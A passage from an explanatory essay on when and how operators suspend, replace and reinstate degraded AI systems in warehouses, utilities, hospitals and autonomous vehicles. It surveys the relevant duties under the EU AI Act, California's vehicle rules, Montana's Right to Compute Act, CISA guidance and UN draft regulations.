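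The provider's announcements are a weak basis for reinstatement. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, reported that the company had dealt with each cause and saw no ongoing issues. But the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's service until 18 September. An operator who had suspended carts should have rerun the test tasks before sending the carts back to work.

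A fault at one provider can also degrade machines at many unrelated companies in the same hour. If ten warehouses rely on the same model and the same agency for emergency drivers, they may all call the agency at once, though each planned on being the only caller.

### Advice and control in plants and utilities

The nuclear industry has been cautious about giving learned software control. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) describes the industry's use of advanced digital systems as sparse. Plants are beginning to plan preventive maintenance with digital twins (computer models of physical equipment). If a twin degrades, engineers can go back to inspecting pumps at fixed intervals. They may replace some parts too early, but the reactor doesn't depend on the twin minute to minute.

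For software that does control equipment, Valiaveedu proposes a design much like Simplex, with a fallback he calls a "Guardian Angel". His examples include emergency diesel generators and the reactor protection system. Both keep the plant safe, but neither supplies customers with electricity, so the owner still needs a way to replace the lost supply.

Valiaveedu also suggests recording how often learned software fails in each range of inputs, and describing the result with a beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate. In its simplest form, the estimated failure rate is

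(failures + 1) / (trials + 2).

Suppose a ventilation controller has failed four times in 5,000 cycles at ordinary temperatures. Its estimated failure rate is 5/5,002, or 0.1%. It has run for only 40 cycles in heatwaves, all without failure, which gives an estimate of 1/42, or 2.4%. The heatwave estimate is higher because there is so little evidence, even though the controller has never failed in one. The plant could let the software control the fans at ordinary temperatures and only advise staff in hot weather.

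Some learned software adjusts itself during operation, for example to compensate for a drifting sensor. Valiaveedu recommends comparing each adjusted version with the original. Otherwise, the software may hide a sensor's failure by compensating for it. The plant also needs to save an earlier version to restore if an adjustment goes wrong.

The effect of suspending a model depends on whether it advises or controls. At a hypothetical waterworks, a model plans when the pumps should run. If it only advises, staff can suspend it and use last week's plan, and the main cost is a higher electricity bill. If it controls the pumps directly, someone or something has to take over before the water runs out. If the water tower holds 600 cubic metres and the town uses 20 a minute, that happens 30 minutes after the pumps stop. An engineer who has to drive to five pumping stations, 15 minutes apart, won't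 reach them all in time.

A waterworks that uses a model to control its pumps could fall back on a float switch in the tower, which starts the pumps when the water level drops. The switch wastes electricity and can't account for tomorrow's demand, but it needs only one measurement and doesn't share the model's data, software or internet connection. Installing it in advance lets staff suspend the model on suspicion alone, when they might otherwise have to leave a degraded model running while they arrange a replacement.

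Even an advisory tool can become hard to suspend if the organisation depends on it. Suppose a hospital model puts the most urgent scans at the front of the queue, and two radiologists read ten scans an hour each. If the hospital suspends the model when 100 scans are waiting, an urgent scan at the back will wait five hours unless someone sorts the queue by hand. The hospital may have reassigned the person who used to do that, or staff may have lost the skill. It can check whether staff can still cope by switching the model off for a planned shift, with extra staff on hand, and timing how long urgent scans wait.

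## Laws and official guidance on suspending AI systems

A waterworks that suspects its pumping model has become unreliable can usually decide for itself whether to switch it off. But lawmakers and regulators have begun to set out duties to detect a decline in reliability, keep a fallback, let a person stop the system, suspend it, report what happened, and justify returning it to service. These duties are spread across several texts, and some of the most detailed are voluntary or not yet in force.

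| Text | Who has to act | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use the systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's vehicle rules | Makers of vehicles at Level 3 and above | Adopted in April 2026 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of certain AI in critical infrastructure | In force since April 2025 |
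| Guidance from the US agency CISA and its partners | Owners and operators of industrial control systems | Voluntary |
| United Nations draft rules on automated driving | Vehicle manufacturers | Not yet in force |

An amendment in 2026 postponed the EU dates. The Act lists AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It is unclear which systems at a waterworks this covers. An explanatory recital describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. On that description, a model that runs the pumps might fall outside the list. The Act's general definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

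Systems in service before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars because the EU regulates cars through separate vehicle laws.

A United Nations forum approved the draft rules on automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026), the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United States doesn't belong to that agreement.

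### To detect decline

The EU AI Act divides monitoring between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 15 requires the provider to design the system to perform consistently throughout its life and to state its accuracy in the instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system as the instructions describe.

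The provider and the deployer both need to monitor the system because they see different faults. A provider with 50 customers can pool their results and find a bad update quickly, while a single waterworks can more easily notice its own sensor drifting. The provider's stated accuracy gives the deployer a normal failure rate to put into a CUSUM monitor, but that rate may not fit the deployer's site. A leak detector that missed 2% of leaks when the provider tested it on new plastic pipes might miss 6% in a town with old iron pipes without having degraded, so the town has to measure its own baseline.

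*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and together they represent seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and dams. The guidance advises operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log the inputs and outputs, and define the limits of safe behaviour. It suggests statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM, and recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. It also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. This matters because most alarms are false when faults are rare.

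California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle to monitor the vehicle and its communication link continuously, with a redundant network. The manufacturer must also explain how it identifies weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition. A company would therefore have to say in advance how its cars recognise fog, but it could choose the method.

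Neither the EU articles nor the CISA guidance sets a time limit for detecting that a system has become less reliable, so a waterworks that checked its model once a year might argue that it was following the provider's instructions.

### To keep a fallback

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this but doesn't require them. Article 26 specifies when a deployer must suspend a system, but not what should replace it. A waterworks with no fallback could therefore comply by switching off the model that controls its chlorine dosing, even if this left the town without safe water. In practice, other EU laws have to fill this gap by requiring operators of essential services to plan for continuity.

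According to CISA, every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they would need, and suggests asking vendors whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to their cloud. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, which would leave operators with less to replace in an emergency.

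As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI and review it every year. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, but the law sets no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The law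 doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether the duty covers a controller that decides when to start a pump. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under a misleading title about "requiring shutdowns".

The fallback for vehicles is usually to stop. California requires a Level 4 or 5 vehicle to be able to come to a complete, controlled stop after a dangerous failure of the driving system. A Level 3 vehicle must be able to do so if its driver doesn't take over. As far as practicable, the vehicle should move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes, or keep going until it reaches a suitable place. The manufacturer must also describe what happens if the communication link fails and which staff deal with a stopped car. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut shows why staffing matters, but describing staff roles doesn't guarantee that enough people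 will be on duty.

The United Nations draft gives manufacturers a similar choice. GlobalAutoRegs lists a June 2026 amendment to a companion regulation. The amendment concerns how a manufacturer describes its system's response to failures, which can include a fallback, redundancy, a diversity of systems, or removing some automated functions.

### To let a person stop the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a person can disregard or reverse their output and can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose someone with the competence, training and authority to do this. Without that authority, a night technician might have to call a manager before pressing the button.

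The words "in a safe state" matter for machines that can't simply stop. Cutting power to a pump may be safe when the water tower is full but dangerous when it is nearly empty, so a compliant stop procedure may have to activate a float switch before disconnecting the model. Article 14 sets no time limit for the stop procedure and requires only that the measures be appropriate and proportionate.

Customers often can't switch off an AI feature that a vendor has built into a device. CISA therefore advises operators to write the conditions for disabling such features into the contract and to keep the ability to disable them. It also advises caution when AI controls equipment directly, because a problem may grow before anyone notices it. In that case a stop button can supplement an automatic safeguard but not replace it, because a person may react too late.

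California's rules give people outside an autonomous vehicle company some power to stop its cars. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send an electronic request for a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company must act on it within two minutes. That is quick enough to keep most of a fleet away from a burning building, but a car at 10 m/s travels 1.2 kilometres in two minutes, so the request would come too late to stop a car that is about to drive over a fire hose.

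### To suspend or restrict use

The EU Act's clearest suspension duty is in Article 26. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. This duty applies even if no fault has been proven and no accident has happened. The nuclear fitness-for-duty rules work the same way when a worker's fitness is questionable. The Act takes its definition of "risk" here from EU product law, where it means a danger greater than is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A slightly less accurate model might not reach that level.

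Article 26 mentions suspension but not restriction. If the sensor behind a chlorine-dosing model began to drift, the waterworks could limit the model to a narrow range of doses that are safe whatever the sensor reads. It could then argue that no unacceptable risk remains and that it has no duty to suspend. That reading seems sensible, but the text is not explicit on this point.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer meets the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and tell the deployers. A single dirty sensor wouldn't normally trigger this duty, because the product itself still meets the requirements. A faulty update might, and the provider may then have to disable the system for every customer at once. The Act doesn't require the provider to check first whether each customer has a working fallback.

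California's rules are more flexible. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the department can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it. A speed limit makes poor visibility less dangerous for each car. Halving a fleet halves the number of cars that a shared fault can stop at once, though it doesn't make any individual car safer. In November 2026, the department banned Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on city streets.

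*California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an article from the trucking news site CCJ, reports that the state can suspend a permit if the federal truck regulator places a vehicle out of service. California also bars manufacturers from letting the driving system in a privately owned vehicle operate on public roads until the vehicle has installed every required update that the manufacturer has validated and released. This keeps old faults off the road, but it could also spread a new one to every car within days if the manufacturer doesn't test updates well before release.

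Montana's law may make it harder for the state to order a suspension. It requires any state or local restriction on the lawful private use of computing that infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the enacted law lists a risk management policy instead. The list isn't exhaustive, so a state agency could still argue that public safety justified an order, but it would have to do so while the system was running.

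### To report

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Article 73 gives the provider up to 15 days to report the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model degrades for a week and staff catch every error, that probably doesn't count as a serious incident, although the provider's monitoring under Article 72 may detect it.

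Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A hospital or waterworks that keeps logs only that long but checks its model once a year may find a decline after deleting the records that would show when it began. Operators should keep logs for longer than the interval between checks.

California's reports are better suited to finding degradation early. The California DMV now collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with the miles driven. Hard braking is common enough to show a change before crashes do. Dividing the counts by miles driven keeps a company from appearing less safe just because it expanded its fleet.

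The United Nations draft also requires monitoring and reporting in service, and GlobalAutoRegs describes a guidance document with templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. But the engineering body SAE pointed out that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle completed a stop in an unsafe place, or when a conflict happened while it was stopping. A car that cut across two lanes to reach the shoulder might be recorded as a success or not recorded at all. Driver assistance has separate rules, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) includes a section on monitoring systems in operation.

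Montana's enacted law doesn't require operators to file reports or send their policies to anyone. CISA recommends that contracts require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a clause would have helped companies that relied on Claude during the faults of August 2025, when the provider received the first complaints weeks before a fix.

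### To justify reinstatement

These texts give the least guidance on reinstatement. Article 26 of the EU Act requires the deployer to suspend a risky system but sets no test for using it again. Presumably the deployer may resume use when it no longer has reason to think the risk exists, whether that conclusion rests on 300 error-free trials or only on the provider's assurance.

A repair that amounts to a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. Restoring the previous week's version would probably not count as a substantial modification. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so the company that released a faulty update also judges whether its repair is good enough.

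California requires a minimum amount of testing before vehicles enter service. Most manufacturers must test for at least 50,000 miles on public roads before they first apply to deploy vehicles, and for another 25,000 before they change certain operating limits. Makers of heavy trucks must test for 500,000 miles with a driver and 500,000 without, some of which they can drive in other states. These requirements specify distances rather than failure rates. By the 3/*r* rule, even 25,000 miles without a failure would show only that failures happen less than once in about 8,300 miles, and California doesn't require a perfect record. To judge what the mileage doesn't show, the department relies on the manufacturer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe).

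KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the November order against Waymo requires effective corrective action but sets no numerical standard for it. A regulator could state in each order which conditions the company must test and how many failures are acceptable.

CISA advises operators to test new systems on separate equipment first, then on realistic equipment that isn't in service, and only then in the plant. The same stages would work for systems returning from suspension. The guidance doesn't specify how long each stage should last or what result is good enough. Fitness-for-duty law is far more specific and sets the number of follow-up tests for a nuclear worker who fails a drug test.

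### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgment

| Text | What triggers suspension or a switch to the fallback | Numerical threshold | Test for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think that use may present a risk | None | None stated |
| California's vehicle rules | Among other grounds, an "unreasonable risk" or "imminent hazard" | None for either ground | In Waymo's case, effective corrective action |
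| CISA guidance | Results below performance and safety thresholds | Each operator sets its own | None stated |
| Montana's enacted law | None | None | None |

California's rules don't define "unreasonable risk", according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. CISA's guidance is equally vague. Its example, a system that predicts generator failures, has targets for cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

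The United Nations forum also favored judgment over fixed tests. In March 2026, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley notes that the companion regulation requires that the system's driving not cause a collision but sets no measurable level of performance. The older UN Regulation 157, by contrast, gives exact times for handing control to a driver.

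A fixed trigger is easy to check, takes effect without waiting for a meeting, and leaves a company less room to explain away bad results. But a threshold that suits one system may be wrong for another, and chance affects every system's results. Suppose a law required the suspension of any warehouse cart that failed more than two of its last 100 tasks. In a given batch of 100 tasks, a healthy cart with a 1% failure rate would have an 8% chance of exceeding that limit. A warehouse with 40 healthy carts would have to suspend about three of them per batch, while a cart with a 5% failure rate would still have a 12% chance of staying in service.

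An operator who relies on judgment to decide when to suspend a system can consider the fallback, the weather and the cause of the fault, but an operator who is losing money can also decide that the evidence is still too weak to act on. A reasonable compromise is to require each operator to set its own thresholds in advance, justify them to the regulator, and report every time it keeps a system running beyond them. CISA already recommends setting thresholds in advance, but its guidance is voluntary, so nobody checks whether operators set them or follow them.

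### Who should decide

The developer usually knows most about the software and can compare results from many customers, but it can lose sales by admitting a fault. The operator sees the local conditions and can act within minutes, but may not be able to tell a faulty model from a faulty sensor. A regulator has no sales to lose, but it depends on reports and usually acts last. For example, California's November order came only after Waymo's cars had again entered a freeway closure.

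Under the EU Act, the deployer can suspend use, the provider can disable or recall the system, and the authorities can order either to take corrective action. This works well for stopping a system, because only one of them has to notice the problem. It works less well for restarting one, since each may assume that another has checked the repair. In California, the manufacturer must convince the department that the problem is fixed before a restriction ends.

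A suspension is harder to handle when a waterworks and its provider disagree about whether to end it. The provider may say it has corrected the dosing model, while the waterworks still sees odd results and wants to keep using its fixed-rate doser. Article 26 does not require the waterworks to resume using the model. Its contract might, however, or might make it pay for every day the model is idle, which would give it a reason to restart early. The waterworks therefore needs to settle who can end a suspension and who pays for it before signing the contract.
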